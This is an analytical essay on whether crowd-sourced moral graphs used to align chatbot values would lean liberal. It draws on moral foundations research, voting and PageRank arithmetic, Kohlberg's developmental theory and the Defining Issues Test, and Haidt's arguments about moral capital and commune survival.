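*Moral foundations theory, political identity, and the depiction of morality* reviews earlier research and concludes that Americans endorse the individualizing foundations more widely than the binding ones, which supports this description of the common ground. For example, it cites a finding that liberals and conservatives used words about harm and fairness equally often but differed in how often they used words related to the binding foundations.

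A bridging rule gives each group a veto. In the example, liberals block the move from care to authority, which only 15% of them accept, while the move from authority to care passes because 55% of conservatives accept it. The rule treats the groups identically, but the only moves it allows between the two kinds of value go from authority to care.

Klingefjord and colleagues also object that the statements bridging favors are often vague. Their example is a principle that a chatbot should choose the response with "the most good qualities". They would rather find a third value that includes what each side cares about, which might also reduce any liberal lean. Suppose one value is to protect a child's feelings, another is to teach the child respect, and a third is to correct the child while preserving the child's dignity. Conservatives might see the third as an improvement on the other two.

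Liberals would also have to see the third value as a gain in wisdom. Someone who starts from protecting the child's feelings must feel that correction adds something the first value lacked. If authority seems irrelevant to that person, the third value will look like a mere shift in focus. The mechanism would then favor third values that keep the care and drop most of the authority. This is a prediction about how liberals would vote, and their votes on stories that end in mixed values could prove it wrong.

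### When conservatives are just as firm

The argument changes if conservatives prefer binding values as strongly as liberals prefer individualizing ones. In that case, 85% of liberals and 15% of conservatives approve of moving from a binding value to an individualizing one. Overall approval is 50% in either direction, so neither gets a majority and the graph has no arrow between the two values.

A missing arrow is not entirely neutral either. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, it leaves room for the model's discretion. A chatbot whose training already inclined it toward one of the two values could keep favoring that value.

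The makeup of the crowd matters a great deal here. If liberals were 52% of the voters, the total would rise to 51.4%, and the graph would gain an arrow that 85% of conservatives reject. Under these conditions, party balance and bridging rules have the effects people expect.

Which case applies may depend on the values in question. In Graham and colleagues' sample, even the most conservative respondents do not, on average, favor the binding foundations nearly as strongly as liberals favor the individualizing ones. On the relevance items, the most conservative respondents rate the individualizing foundations 0.29 points above the binding ones, while liberals rate them 1.43 points above. On the agreement items, the most conservative respondents rate the individualizing foundations 0.33 points below the binding ones, while liberals rate them 1.69 points above.

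Comparing authority with care alone gives a different result. On the agreement items, the most conservative respondents rate authority 1.01 points above care, and liberals rate it 1.14 points below, so the opposing preferences are nearly equal in size. One of the authority items is about children learning respect, so one would expect the most contested arrows in the parenting scenario. Yet the institute reported broad agreement on the move from discipline to curiosity. Perhaps this was because the story presented discipline as a means to achievement, or because strongly conservative participants objected but were too few to affect the result.

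### How PageRank could enlarge a small lean

Turning votes into arrows exaggerates a lean. Under the simple majority rule, a move with 51% approval gets the same arrow as a move with 95%, and a move with 49% gets none. PageRank then passes support along the arrows, so a single arrow between two groups of values can change which value wins.

Suppose five values apply in one context. Three are binding values that form a chain, each wiser than the one before. The other two are individualizing values, and the second is wiser than the first. No arrows connect the two chains. With the usual constant of 0.85, the top binding value wins with about 31% of the total score, compared with about 22% for the top individualizing value.

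Adding one arrow from the top binding value to the lower individualizing value raises the top individualizing value to about 30% and lowers the top binding value to 21%. All the support that had built up among the binding values now flows through the lower individualizing value to the top one, even though nobody compared the top one with any binding value. An arrow from the top individualizing value to the lowest binding one would help the binding side in the same way. PageRank therefore produces a liberal lean only if the arrows between the two kinds of value tend to run toward care and fairness.

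Agreement can also shrink along a chain without this showing up in the PageRank scores. Suppose 85% of liberals and 55% of conservatives approve of each step in a three-step chain, and each person's answers to the steps are independent. Every step passes a bridging rule, but only 61% of liberals and 17% of conservatives would approve of all three, or 39% of the whole crowd. The real loss of support would surely be smaller, since someone who likes the first step will often like the second.

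Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge assuming that people's judgments carry over from one step to the next. They think their data support this for at least one step and call for more research. In its earlier design document, the Meaning Alignment Institute proposed a setting for how far up the "wisdom gradient" to go when choosing winners. Counting only direct votes would be easier to defend as democratic, while following longer chains might find wiser values. A lower setting would limit how much PageRank could add to a lean, but would also make it harder for uncommon values to rise, including those of a small religious community.

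### What has to be true for the argument to hold

The arithmetic is correct, but it uses assumed percentages. For the view to hold, liberals must rank individualizing values well above binding ones, and conservatives must have a weaker preference or none. Averages from a volunteer sample suggest this, but the two halves of the questionnaire give different results for how conservatives rank care and authority, and studies of relative priorities further complicate the evidence. Democrats and Republicans must also resemble liberals and conservatives closely enough for the results to apply to them.

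The ratings must also predict how people vote on stories. On a questionnaire, people rate how much something matters to right and wrong in general, but when they vote, they judge whether a particular person grew wiser in a particular situation. A conservative might give loyalty a modest score and still think that a man who learned to stand by his brother had grown wiser, and a liberal might agree. If liberals often accept well-told stories that end in loyalty or respect, the 85% and 15% in the example are too far apart, and the lean shrinks.

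A lean also requires enough pairs that match a value of one kind with a value of the other. GPT-4 chose which values to pair, and its choices may have kept most comparisons within a single foundation. For example, few people would see the upgrade from a bulleted list of viewpoints to critical thinking as a choice between care and authority. The PageRank example shows that even one arrow between the two kinds can matter, but only if it connects to a chain that leads to a winning value.

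Finally, the example assumed that voters saw stories in both directions, told equally well. If the model wrote a story about a parent who moves from discipline to curiosity but none about a parent who learns the worth of discipline, voters could not produce an arrow from curiosity to discipline. Any resulting lean would come from the choice of stories, regardless of the voters' moral foundations.

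## The view that the moral gap between the parties is too uneven to predict a lean

Skeptics doubt that liberals and conservatives bring steady moral priorities to every story they read, as the argument for a liberal lean assumes. They think the moral gap between the two sides is smaller than the best-known estimates, nearly vanishes in parts of the population, and changes with the group or leader that a question mentions. If so, questionnaire averages would poorly predict how Republicans and Democrats vote on stories about abortion or homework.

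### The size of the gap

*Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2021) is the broadest check on the original 2009 finding. This meta-analysis pooled 605 effect sizes from earlier studies, covering 89 samples and 33,804 participants. It also included a separate analysis of 192,870 volunteers who filled in moral questionnaires on the website YourMorals.org.

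*Do liberals and conservatives really have different moral foundations* (Young, 2021) found the same basic pattern in independent samples, but the differences were about twice as large in the website's data. People who seek out a questionnaire about morality are probably more interested in politics than most and hold more extreme views. The averages behind the lean argument also came from volunteers, so they may be too far apart for the same reason.

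In a companion analysis of 96,851 people in 91 countries and territories, Castilla-Estévez (2026), *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, found effects "quite similar" to those in the 2021 study. The table shows the correlations, which can range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. The last column is calculated from the correlations, assuming that scores follow bell curves. It shows how often, in a randomly chosen pair, the person expected to score higher does so, compared with 50% by chance.

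| Foundation | Correlation with conservatism | Who scores higher in a random pair |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.15 | The more liberal person, 55% of the time |
| Fairness | −0.24 | The more liberal person, 58% |
| Loyalty | 0.28 | The more conservative person, 59% |
| Authority | 0.39 | The more conservative person, 63% |
| Purity | 0.36 | The more conservative person, 62% |

Even on authority, where the gap is largest, the more liberal of two people scores higher more than a third of the time.

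Some of the gap may also come from the questionnaire itself. Castilla-Estévez found that the standard 30-item version produced stronger correlations than other instruments, by about 0.17 for authority. A review, *Moral Foundations Theory* (2023), reports much lower correlations when researchers analyze texts instead of questionnaire answers. Participants in the moral graph trial talked to a chatbot and voted on stories, so the questionnaire figures could overstate their differences.

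### Where the gap shrinks

In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), Kivikangas writes that liberals and conservatives are more alike when they are less invested in politics. Among Black and Hispanic respondents who were little invested in politics, liberals and conservatives did not differ at all on the moral foundations. Young adds that in representative samples of Black Americans, conservatism was only very weakly linked to authority and purity.

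Both findings bear on the trial. Many of its paid participants may have cared less about politics than the volunteers at YourMorals.org. The trial also sorted people by party. Most Black voters support Democrats, but if ideology is a poor predictor of how Black Americans rate authority, party probably is too. A Black Democrat who goes to church every week might welcome a story about learning to respect one's elders.

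The moral gap also depends on the type of conservatism. Social conservatism is linked mainly to loyalty, authority and purity, while economic conservatism is linked more to lower scores on care and fairness. In a representative sample of Finns, Kivikangas, Lönnqvist and Ravaja (2017) found that conservatism was associated with the binding foundations but had almost no link with care or fairness. The Republican Party includes people who joined over taxes and people who joined over abortion, and a Republican average mixes the two. The gap also varies by sex. Conservative women rated care about as highly as liberal women did, so the care gap came from the men.

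Across countries, Castilla-Estévez found a wider gap in individualistic cultures and a narrower one in traditional cultures and in samples that were more conservative on average. A worldwide moral graph could therefore show a different pattern from an American one. But this variation does little to support the skeptics' case about the 2023 trial, because Kivikangas and colleagues found larger gaps in the United States and New Zealand than in the European countries they compared.

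### Whose authority, and loyalty to whom

Many questionnaire items mention or suggest a group. For example, one loyalty item is about love for one's country. Voelkel and Brandt (2018), in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, point out that someone who scores low on it may still value loyalty, and that liberals might score higher if the item mentioned a labor union.

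They tested this in two experiments, publishing their predictions and analysis plans beforehand. In the first, 542 Americans each answered one of four versions of the questionnaire. One kept the original wording, and the other three named either liberals, conservatives or middle-class people in every item. For example, an item about justice in society became one about justice for people who are liberal.

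The table shows how much the average rating, on a scale from 0 to 5, changed with each step toward the conservative end of a seven-point ideology scale. A positive number means conservatives gave higher ratings than liberals. An asterisk marks results too close to zero to distinguish from chance.

| Foundation | Original wording | Conservatives named | Middle-class people named | Liberals named |
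|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | −0.10 | −0.04* | −0.12 | −0.23 |
| Loyalty | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.12 | −0.10 |
| Authority | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.16 | −0.06* |
| Purity | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.05* |

For care, the group named made no clear difference, and liberals scored slightly higher throughout.

The skeptics' best evidence is that the usual gap disappeared for authority and purity, and reversed for loyalty, when the items named liberals. But when the items named middle-class people, a group that belongs to neither side, conservatives still scored higher on all three binding foundations. With that wording, the most liberal and most conservative respondents would be about 1.0 point apart on authority, compared with 1.6 under the original wording, and the reduction could be due to chance.

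In the second experiment, 416 Americans rated how wrong acts were, such as a student calling her professor a fool in class. Conservatives condemned disrespect and disloyalty more than liberals did, except when the story involved liberals. Each side condemned harm to its own people more strongly than the other side did. When the story named no political group, conservatives judged unfairness slightly more harshly than liberals did, which neither theory being tested had predicted. Voelkel and Brandt conclude that liberals and conservatives hold somewhat different values but also favor their own group.

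The moral gap also depends on how "fused" people are with their country, meaning how deeply aligned with it they feel. In three studies of Americans, reported in *Deep Alignment with Country Shrinks the Moral Gap Between Conservatives and Liberals*, Talaifar and Swann found that conservatives endorsed the binding foundations more than liberals did only among people with weak or moderate fusion. Strongly fused liberals endorsed them as much as strongly fused conservatives, and more than the average conservative.

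A transition story about obedience needs someone for the character to obey. Liberals might reject a story in which a woman learns to defer to her pastor but accept one in which she learns to defer to her doctor, and some conservatives might do the opposite. Most moral graph values about authority would not specify the authority figure, so the language model would choose one when it wrote the story. The direction of the votes could then vary from arrow to arrow even if no voter changed their general view of authority.

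The issue may matter as much as the characters. *Values in Context* (Teas, Hanson and colleagues) reports five studies, with 3,327 participants, of whether liberals and conservatives drew on different foundations when they felt moral conviction about an issue. The political differences were inconsistent across issues. A lean in the abortion scenario would therefore be weak evidence of a lean in the parenting scenario.

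### Whether politics comes before morality

Moral foundations theory treats moral intuitions as a source of political views. Hatemi and colleagues argued in 2019 that the influence runs mostly the other way, from ideology to moral foundations. On this account, a man who becomes conservative because his friends are conservative may later rate authority and purity more highly.

*Moral “foundations” as the product of motivated social cognition* (2020) also questions whether the foundations are basic. It belongs to a line of research that explains conservatism partly as a way to reduce fear and uncertainty, and it attributes the binding concerns to such motives. Haidt and Graham have objected that this research shows contempt for principles that conservatives sincerely hold.

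If Hatemi and colleagues are right, the drift model is weakened more than the forecast for a single vote. Eriksson and Strimling assume that people's moral concerns determine which arguments can move them. If politics comes first, party loyalty might determine this instead, and conservatives might be no more open to liberal arguments than liberals are to conservative ones. The order matters less for a single vote, because a Republican who learned to rate authority highly from other Republicans still rates it highly when the story appears. But those ratings could change when the party changes, so a moral graph could become outdated even if no one had grown wiser.

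### What the revised questionnaire changes

The original questionnaire has one fairness score. In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), Atari, Haidt and colleagues split fairness into equality and proportionality in a revised 36-item version, the MFQ-2. They then examined ideology among 3,902 people in 19 countries. Care and equality were associated with liberal views, and proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity with conservative views.

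The old fairness score therefore combined a liberal concern with a conservative one. In a mostly American sample, people's scores on equality and proportionality were almost unrelated, yet both rose with the old fairness score. This makes it harder to count whether a crowd's judgments favor liberal or conservative values. Suppose a crowd judges it wiser to reward children for effort than to give every child the same. Under the classic scheme, proportionality and equality both belong to fairness, so this judgment would not count toward a lean in either direction. In American data from the MFQ-2, however, proportionality clusters with loyalty, authority and purity, so the same judgment would count as conservative.

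The MFQ-2 results also weaken the idea that crowds naturally prefer individualizing values. On average, people rated care above authority in 16 of the 19 countries, all but Colombia, Mexico and Peru, but they rated authority above equality in all 19. The sample did not include the United States, and a foundation's average depends partly on how its items are worded. Still, if we crudely assume that people call a move wiser when they rate the new value's foundation higher, many of these crowds would approve both a move from authority to care and a move from equality to authority. The direction of the graph's lean would then depend on which liberal value the stories featured.

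Atari and colleagues also found that the division into individualizing and binding foundations, which is clear in American data, did not appear in most of the other countries. In 16 of the 19, all six foundations formed a single cluster. In *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*, Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) plan to test whether loyalty to one's group and loyalty to one's country are separate foundations. If they are, that would fit the finding that liberals' loyalty depends on its object.

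### Whether conservatives put binding values first

If conservatives put binding values first as firmly as liberals put individualizing values first, the two groups' votes cancel out, and the graph has disputed pairs of values but no lean.

*Researchers uncover different hierarchies of moral concern among liberals and conservatives* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study by Costa and Moreira, two psychologists in Portugal, that looked directly at the relative priorities of 425 Portuguese adults. Relative to their own averages, liberals favored care and fairness, and conservatives favored loyalty, authority and purity.

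This seems to be the result the skeptics need, but relative scores are easy to misread. A person's five relative scores add up to zero, so a conservative who rates purity higher than a liberal does will have a lower relative score for care even if both rate care the same. Conservatives can also give a value higher relative priority than liberals do without ranking it first. In the 2012 averages for the relevance items, they gave authority a higher relative priority than liberals did but still rated care above it.

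Costa and Moreira also grouped participants by their pattern of scores and found three profiles:

- "Individuators", about 38% of the sample, scored high on care and fairness and low on the other three foundations. They were the most likely to call themselves liberal.
- "High Moralists", about 26%, scored high on all five, with especially high scores on the binding foundations. They were religious, conservative and resistant to social change.
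- "Low Moralists", about 20%, scored below average on all five. They tended to identify with the political right and shared the High Moralists' economic conservatism, but they were less religious and less attached to tradition.

(The shares leave about 16% of the sample unaccounted for.)

The Low Moralists contradict the usual picture of conservatives as people with broad moral concerns, but they don't necessarily help the case against a lean. Suppose 85% of Individuators approve of a move from a binding value to an individualizing one, only 15% of High Moralists do, and Low Moralists split evenly. With the three groups in the proportions above, about 55% of voters would approve, and a simple majority rule would add the arrow. The High Moralists are as firm as the Individuators, but there are fewer of them, and the rest of the right doesn't vote with them. If the two groups were equal in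 number, the total would be exactly 50%.

These proportions may not hold elsewhere. Costa and Moreira recruited through snowball sampling, in which participants invite people they know. Of the 425 participants, 301 were women, who were more likely than men to be Individuators. Portugal's mix of religion and politics also differs from that of the United States.

Forced choices offer a more direct test of what people put first. *Moral trade‐offs reveal foundational representations that predict unique variance in political attitudes* (2024) compares the standard questionnaire with a task that makes people choose between moral foundations. In the task, conservatism was associated with favoring authority and loyalty, and liberalism with favoring care and fairness. But care had the highest average score at 0.75, followed by fairness at 0.50, loyalty at 0.43 and authority at 0.42.

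By a rough estimate from the published correlations, someone one standard deviation more conservative than the sample's average would score about 0.72 on care, 0.47 on authority, 0.45 on loyalty and 0.43 on fairness. On the questionnaire, the same calculation puts fairness slightly above authority, about 3.6 to 3.4. So these conservatives seem to put care first on both measures, while the order of fairness and authority depends on whether they have to choose.

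If votes on stories work like these choices, the skeptics would be right about only some moves between values. Moves from authority to fairness would divide the parties, but moves from authority to care could still win support from both.

### How much of a lean would remain

The lean may not shrink even where the skeptics are right that the gap is smaller. A voter's approval of an upgrade depends on how that voter ranks two values, while the political gap is the distance between two groups of voters. If everyone in both parties preferred care to authority by the same amount, there would be no gap, but the arrows would still point toward care.

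The earlier rough calculation, based on the relevance items, gave 85% approval among liberals and 61% among conservatives for a move from a binding value to an individualizing one. With equal groups, that is 73% overall. Suppose the true gap between the groups' average preferences is half as large, which is possible because the website data are inflated. If both groups are really closer to the middle, approval becomes 80% and 68%, for a total of 74%, almost unchanged. If only the liberals are closer to the conservatives, approval becomes 74% and 61%, and the total falls to 68%.

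A smaller gap therefore reduces the lean mainly when liberals value loyalty, authority and purity more than the averages suggest. Talaifar and Swann found this among liberals who are deeply aligned with their country, and it could explain why the gap disappeared when Voelkel and Brandt's items named liberals. In those cases the lean should be weaker and might reverse. There is less reason to expect this when a story concerns a neutral group or sets care against obedience to a church.

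A lean that appears only in some contexts would still affect a chatbot, because the moral graph has separate winning values for each context. A conservative lean in stories about doctors would not offset a liberal lean in the advice a Christian girl receives about abortion.

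## Whether a liberal lean would be moral growth or a loss

A moral graph could lean liberal without being faulty, because people may really come to favor care and fairness over the binding values of loyalty, authority and purity as they grow wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues write that a better value addresses "an error or omission" in the one it replaces, and a lean could involve either. Psychologists were debating whether such a shift is growth or loss decades before moral graphs existed. On a developmental view, deference to authority is an error that people correct as they mature. Defenders of the binding values reply that someone who leaves loyalty and authority behind has lost something, so the supposedly wiser value contains a new omission.

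### From obedience to principle

The developmental view goes back to Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist who began studying moral reasoning in the late 1950s. He asked people to solve moral dilemmas and explain their answers, and he sorted the explanations into six stages on three levels:

- At the preconventional level (stages 1 and 2), people think about punishments and rewards.
- At the conventional level (stages 3 and 4), they think about what others expect of them, and later about law, order and their duties to existing authorities.
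- At the postconventional level (stages 5 and 6), they judge laws and customs by principles, above all principles of justice and rights.

Kohlberg believed that people everywhere go through these stages in the same order, although many stop partway, and that the higher stages are morally better. Haidt and Graham, who reject much of this theory, explain that in it children advance as they practice seeing a situation from other people's perspectives, and in time they can recognize that a rule treats someone unfairly, whoever made it.

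Suppose a man discovers that his neighbor is a convict who escaped years ago and has lived honestly since. At stage 4, he might report the neighbor because citizens have a duty to uphold the law. At the postconventional level, he would ask what the law is for and whether more prison would serve that purpose here. He might still report him, but no longer out of deference to the law as such. By the moral graph's standard, this looks like a gain in wisdom, because a person who understands what makes an authority worth obeying doesn't need a separate rule of obedience.

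*A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) replaces Kohlberg's stages with a gradual change in how often a person relies on each way of thinking. It keeps the view that "higher is better" in an ethical sense but no longer ties the top level to any one philosophy. A companion paper, *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies* (Narvaez, Getz and colleagues, 1999), defines postconventional thinking by ideals that people can share and that are open to public debate. This definition covers left-leaning philosophers as well as communitarian ones, whom the paper places on the right. By this standard, a move toward care is not automatically development, because someone who adopts a slogan about compassion because all his friends have is still thinking conventionally.

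Rest and colleagues also say that their theory works best for macromorality, which concerns laws, institutions and roles in society. They contrast it with micromorality, which concerns how people treat those they deal with face to face. People admire impartiality in macromorality, but "unswerving loyalty" and dedication to particular others in micromorality. The parenting scenario in the moral graph trial is mostly a face-to-face matter, so the theory gives less support to a liberal lean there than it would in a question about how courts should treat protesters.

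### How the Defining Issues Test works

Kohlberg's interviews were laborious to score, and very few people in them reached the postconventional level. In the 1970s the psychologist James Rest developed a multiple-choice alternative, the Defining Issues Test (DIT). Respondents read six dilemmas and, after each one, rate a list of considerations and rank the most important. One stage 4 consideration is whether citizens have a duty to report an escaped criminal whatever the circumstances.

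The main result is the P score, the share of a person's rankings that goes to postconventional considerations. In the usual scoring, the top four considerations in each dilemma earn 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, for a total of 60 across the test:

P = 100 × (points for postconventional considerations) / 60

Someone who ranks one postconventional consideration first and another third in every dilemma earns 36 of the 60 points, for a P score of 60.

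The P score measures which arguments people prefer when they see them, which may differ from the arguments they could produce themselves. Rest and colleagues think this is an advantage, because people know more than they can put into words. They also suspect that interviews echo the interviewer's theory. They write that Kohlberg's participants sounded like the philosopher John Rawls, while those of his critic Carol Gilligan sounded like feminists. People who vote on a transition story are also responding to a ready-made text, so any effect of politics on P scores could plausibly appear in the votes too.

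### Whether the scale measures maturity or politics

Liberals tend to get higher P scores. Narvaez and colleagues count 37 significant associations between the test and liberal political attitudes, usually with correlations of .40 to .60, which means the two measures share 16% to 36% of their variation.

In *The relationship between moral reasoning and political orientation*, Emler, Renwick and Malone (1983) found that left-wing students scored higher on moral reasoning than moderate and right-wing students. But the moderate and right-wing students' scores rose when they answered as a radical would. Narvaez and colleagues quote Emler and colleagues' explanation that moral reasoning and political attitudes are "by and large one and the same thing".

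This is hard to explain if the score marks the highest level of reasoning a person has reached. A beginner who pretends to be a chess grandmaster still plays like a beginner. The right-wing students apparently already recognized the postconventional considerations but thought other considerations mattered more when answering for themselves.

Markoulis (1989), in *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning*, tested this interpretation in a different political culture, with 75 politically active students and graduates. They completed a measure of moral reasoning from their own political perspective and from a contrasting one. Markoulis concluded that the results supported Emler and colleagues but noted some limitations. The instruction to switch sides may have shaped the answers. People can also tell moral arguments apart without understanding them. For example, a conservative student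 may know that radicals talk about rights and pick every item that mentions rights, without seeing why anyone finds those items convincing.

A later study of political stereotypes also suggests that conservatives know how liberals think. In *Can't We All Disagree More Constructively?*, a chapter of *The Righteous Mind* (2012), Haidt reports that he, Graham and Nosek gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to more than 2,000 Americans. A third answered as themselves, a third as a "typical liberal" and a third as a "typical conservative". Moderates and conservatives predicted both sides' answers most accurately, and people who called themselves very liberal were the least accurate. Markoulis's caution applies here too, since people can guess an opponent's answers without understanding the reasons behind them. Still, if conservatives were simply at an earlier stage, we would expect liberals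 to understand conservatives better than conservatives understand liberals.

Narvaez and colleagues replied to Emler by asking whether the P score predicts anything that politics doesn't. They surveyed two churches in the same neighborhood of Minnesota's Twin Cities, one with a liberal reputation (United Church of Christ) and one with a conservative reputation (American Baptist). After they removed incomplete and inconsistent questionnaires, 96 members remained. The average P score was 41.7 at the liberal church and 32.4 at the Baptist church, but the two groups overlapped a great deal. If scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen member of the liberal church would outscore a randomly chosen member of the Baptist church about 69% of the time.

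The researchers then used P scores, fundamentalist belief and self-rated conservatism to predict each person's support for civil liberties on issues such as abortion, free speech and religion in schools. They repeated the analysis with 62 students at a public university. The first three rows of the table give each measure's weight with the other two held constant. A weight of .40 means a rise of one standard deviation in that measure goes with a rise of .40 standard deviations in support for civil liberties.

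| | Church members | Students |
|---|---|---|
| P score | .40 | .27 |
| Fundamentalist belief | −.38 | −.25 |
| Conservative self-description | −.22 | −.52 |
| Variation explained by all three | 62% | 68% |

In both groups, the P score clearly added information beyond a person's political label and religious beliefs, so Narvaez and colleagues reject the idea that it only measures liberalism. They also deny that conservatives are liberals who stopped developing, and point out that people can take conservative positions for reasons unrelated to stage 4 thinking.

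But the extra information might not be about maturity. The political measure was a single question with five possible answers, which can't capture all of a person's politics. Two people who both choose the middle answer may differ over policing or religion in schools, and the P score may pick up some of that difference. The outcome measure was also political. Irene Getz, one of the researchers, had built it from the items that most sharply divided a group known for defending civil liberties from one that defended them selectively. Narvaez and colleagues assumed that the test measures maturity, citing earlier research.

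Two smaller studies also address the charge that the DIT is politically biased. *The Influence of Political Ideology on DIT Scores* tested 115 students and suggests that the signs of bias reported earlier by two accounting researchers, Fisher and Sweeney, may have come from the seven-point scale they used to sort people by politics. In *Moral judgment personality and attitude to authority*, adolescents' DIT scores were related to their political attitudes but not to how they felt about their mothers, fathers, the police or the government. A preference for principled reasoning therefore doesn't seem to be a general dislike of people in charge.

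A scale can correlate with politics and still measure maturity. If members of one party knew more first aid, scores on a first-aid exam would correlate with party, but the exam would still test first aid. Doctors could check the answers without knowing how anyone voted. A maturity scale needs a similar check that doesn't depend on politics.

In defense of Kohlberg, Narvaez and colleagues cite more than 400 articles, including studies that compare age and education groups, follow the same people over time, or link scores to behavior. This is good evidence that something develops, but people also pick up political opinions as they grow older. In *The relation of political attitude to constraint-oriented and prosocial moral reasoning*, Eisenberg found that among 76 students in grades 7 to 12, the older ones were both more liberal and more advanced in moral reasoning. Their reasoning may have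 made them more liberal, or they may have learned both from the same teachers and friends. Years of schooling can't explain the gap in P scores between the two churches, because the Baptists had more education but scored lower.

Emler and colleagues therefore have a strong case that a low score doesn't prove a lack of ability, while Narvaez and colleagues have shown that the score isn't just a measure of political identity. We can't infer from either result whether a crowd that prefers principle to deference has matured. Nor can we infer it from the long drift of American opinion toward liberal positions, since a view can spread without making its holders wiser.

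The church study suggests which kinds of deference might hold people back. Once the other measures were included, fundamentalist belief helped predict people's views on civil liberties, but how central faith was to their lives did not. Narvaez and colleagues speculate that a religion blocks the move to postconventional thinking if it forbids people to question its authority. On this account, the trial's upgrade from "Religious Adherence" to "Faith-anchored personal growth" could be development without loss of faith.

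### The case that binding values carry knowledge

The anthropologist Richard Shweder titled his 1982 critique of Kohlberg "Liberalism as Destiny". As Narvaez and colleagues summarize it, he thought Kohlberg had presented a liberal bias as a fact about how minds develop. According to a textbook summary from Maricopa Community Colleges, he was troubled that much of the world puts social roles, tradition and group harmony above personal freedom, and Kohlberg's scale makes those societies look less developed.

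Some of the ranking came from philosophy. Campbell and Christopher (1996), in *Moral Development Theory*, trace it to Immanuel Kant, for whom moral action meant following formal rules out of duty. A scale built on such assumptions will tend to rank impartial principles above duty to one's family or congregation, no matter who is being studied.

Shweder proposed three kinds of ethics instead of a single scale of moral development. An ethic of autonomy protects individuals and their choices. An ethic of community protects families, institutions and the roles within them. An ethic of divinity treats people as souls and tries to keep them from degradation. All three can be elaborate and well reasoned. A person who moves from community to autonomy has changed ethics, but showing that the change was moral growth takes a further argument. Heasman (2015), in *The cultural psychology of morality*,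 reports on a lecture in which Shweder was still examining the tension between respect for cultural differences and a commitment to liberalism. Heasman writes that anthropologists and psychologists feel this tension especially strongly because their own ethics is a liberal one of autonomy.

Haidt and Graham build on Shweder's work and note that most leading moral psychologists worked in two of the most liberal communities in the United States, around Cambridge, Massachusetts, and Berkeley, California. They also looked at the abstracts of articles about morality in a major social psychology journal from 1995 to 2005. Only 27% mentioned loyalty, 18% authority and 15% purity. Articles that discussed these concerns usually treated them as vices, presenting loyalty as prejudice and hierarchy as oppression.

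Haidt and Graham think the societies that need explaining are the few in which morality has "shrunk" to care and fairness. They suggest that markets, science, wealth, mobility and diversity caused this. People who have moved away from home and live among strangers no longer have shared traditions on which they can easily base their rules. If so, the liberal pattern may be an adaptation to this kind of life, and the same value could be wiser in a diverse city than in a close-knit congregation. A moral graph could record this difference, but only if its contexts mention the community, which a context such as "When advising someone in distress" does not.

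Binding values aren't wise just because they are common. Haidt and Graham themselves say that most traditional cultures have no highly developed idea of individual rights, and few people would now call that a strength. Their better argument concerns old institutions. They cite the historian Jerry Muller, who holds that an institution's long survival is some evidence that it meets a human need, often one other than its official purpose. They also quote the conservative writer Irving Kristol, who saw "a collective wisdom incarnate" in such institutions, even when nobody can explain why they work.

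On this view, someone who obeys only those rules whose purpose he can state will discard some important ones. A daughter may see no point in her family's weekly dinner and stop attending. Years later, after others have done the same, the family may find that nobody knows who needs help. Had she asked what the dinner was for, as postconventional reasoners ask of each duty, she would have had no good answer at the time.

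The argument about stored knowledge is a reason to give tradition the benefit of the doubt, which is a much weaker demand than obedience. Haidt and Graham used it in 2007 to explain why conservatives opposed same-sex marriage, yet they themselves expected marriage to become "better and stronger" where gay couples could marry. Haidt also borrows Muller's distinction between conservatives, who defend a custom because it helps people live well, and orthodox believers, who want society to match a higher moral order. The trial participant who said that the girl should do what Jesus would want sounds more orthodox than conservative, and the argument about stored knowledge would not capture that participant's main reason for obedience.

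### Moral capital and the survival of communes

Binding values help to maintain what Haidt calls moral capital, the degree to which a community has values, norms, practices and institutions that fit human psychology and enable it to restrain selfishness and cooperate. One sign of it is that people in a small town can leave their bicycles unlocked. Haidt thinks liberal reformers tend to overlook moral capital and reduce it by changing too much too quickly.

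Haidt illustrates the idea with imaginary communes, each founded by 25 adults who know and trust one another. One values self-expression and tolerance, while another values conformity and loyalty. He expects the first to attract more recruits and the second to last longer, because it can better control selfish behavior.

The example draws on research by the anthropologist Richard Sosis into 19th-century communes in the United States. *Views of the Weird*, Christianity Today's review of Haidt's book, reports that 39% of the religious communes were still going after 20 years, compared with 6% of the secular ones. *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) tested the theory that religious demands for sacrifice help a group cooperate, using data on the rituals and restrictions that 83 such communes imposed.

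The gap in survival is large, but religious and secular communes differed in other ways too. In *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006) point out that most earlier studies had not accounted for this. They followed 454 modern American communes from 1995 to 2000, during which 86% of the religious communes and 78% of the others survived. Once they controlled for other characteristics, religion no longer had a statistically significant effect. Communes that were larger, older or owned their land were more likely to survive.

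This weakens the case for a religious advantage without refuting it. Because of missing data, the full analysis covered only 233 communes, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. In the simple comparison, religious communes had about 1.8 times the odds of survival. In the full analysis, the estimate was still about 1.5 times, but that could be due to chance. Controlling for age may also hide part of the effect. If religion had already helped some communes last longer, the analysis would count that benefit as an effect of age. The sample also left out monasteries and Hutterite colonies, which are among the strictest religious communities.

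Even a firm result about religion would not establish Haidt's point about loyalty and conformity. He says belief in gods and costly religious rituals were crucial to the success of the real communes, but his thought experiment sets religion aside. Bader and colleagues tested a few rough measures of authority and strictness, including whether a commune had a recognized leader, charged a fee to join or required members to share their income, and none made a significant difference.

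Survival is also a poor measure of wisdom. Bader and colleagues note that a commune can succeed in other ways, such as by meeting its own goals or influencing society. Haidt writes that a cult or a fascist nation can have high moral capital, and that a cohesive community can use its efficiency to harm outsiders. He adds that conservatives often fail to notice certain kinds of victims. Moral capital helps a group live up to its moral vision, whether or not that vision is good. It is a reason to ask what a community would lose if its members stopped valuing loyalty, but not a way to judge whether the loss would be worth accepting.

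### Whether the wiser value is the broader one

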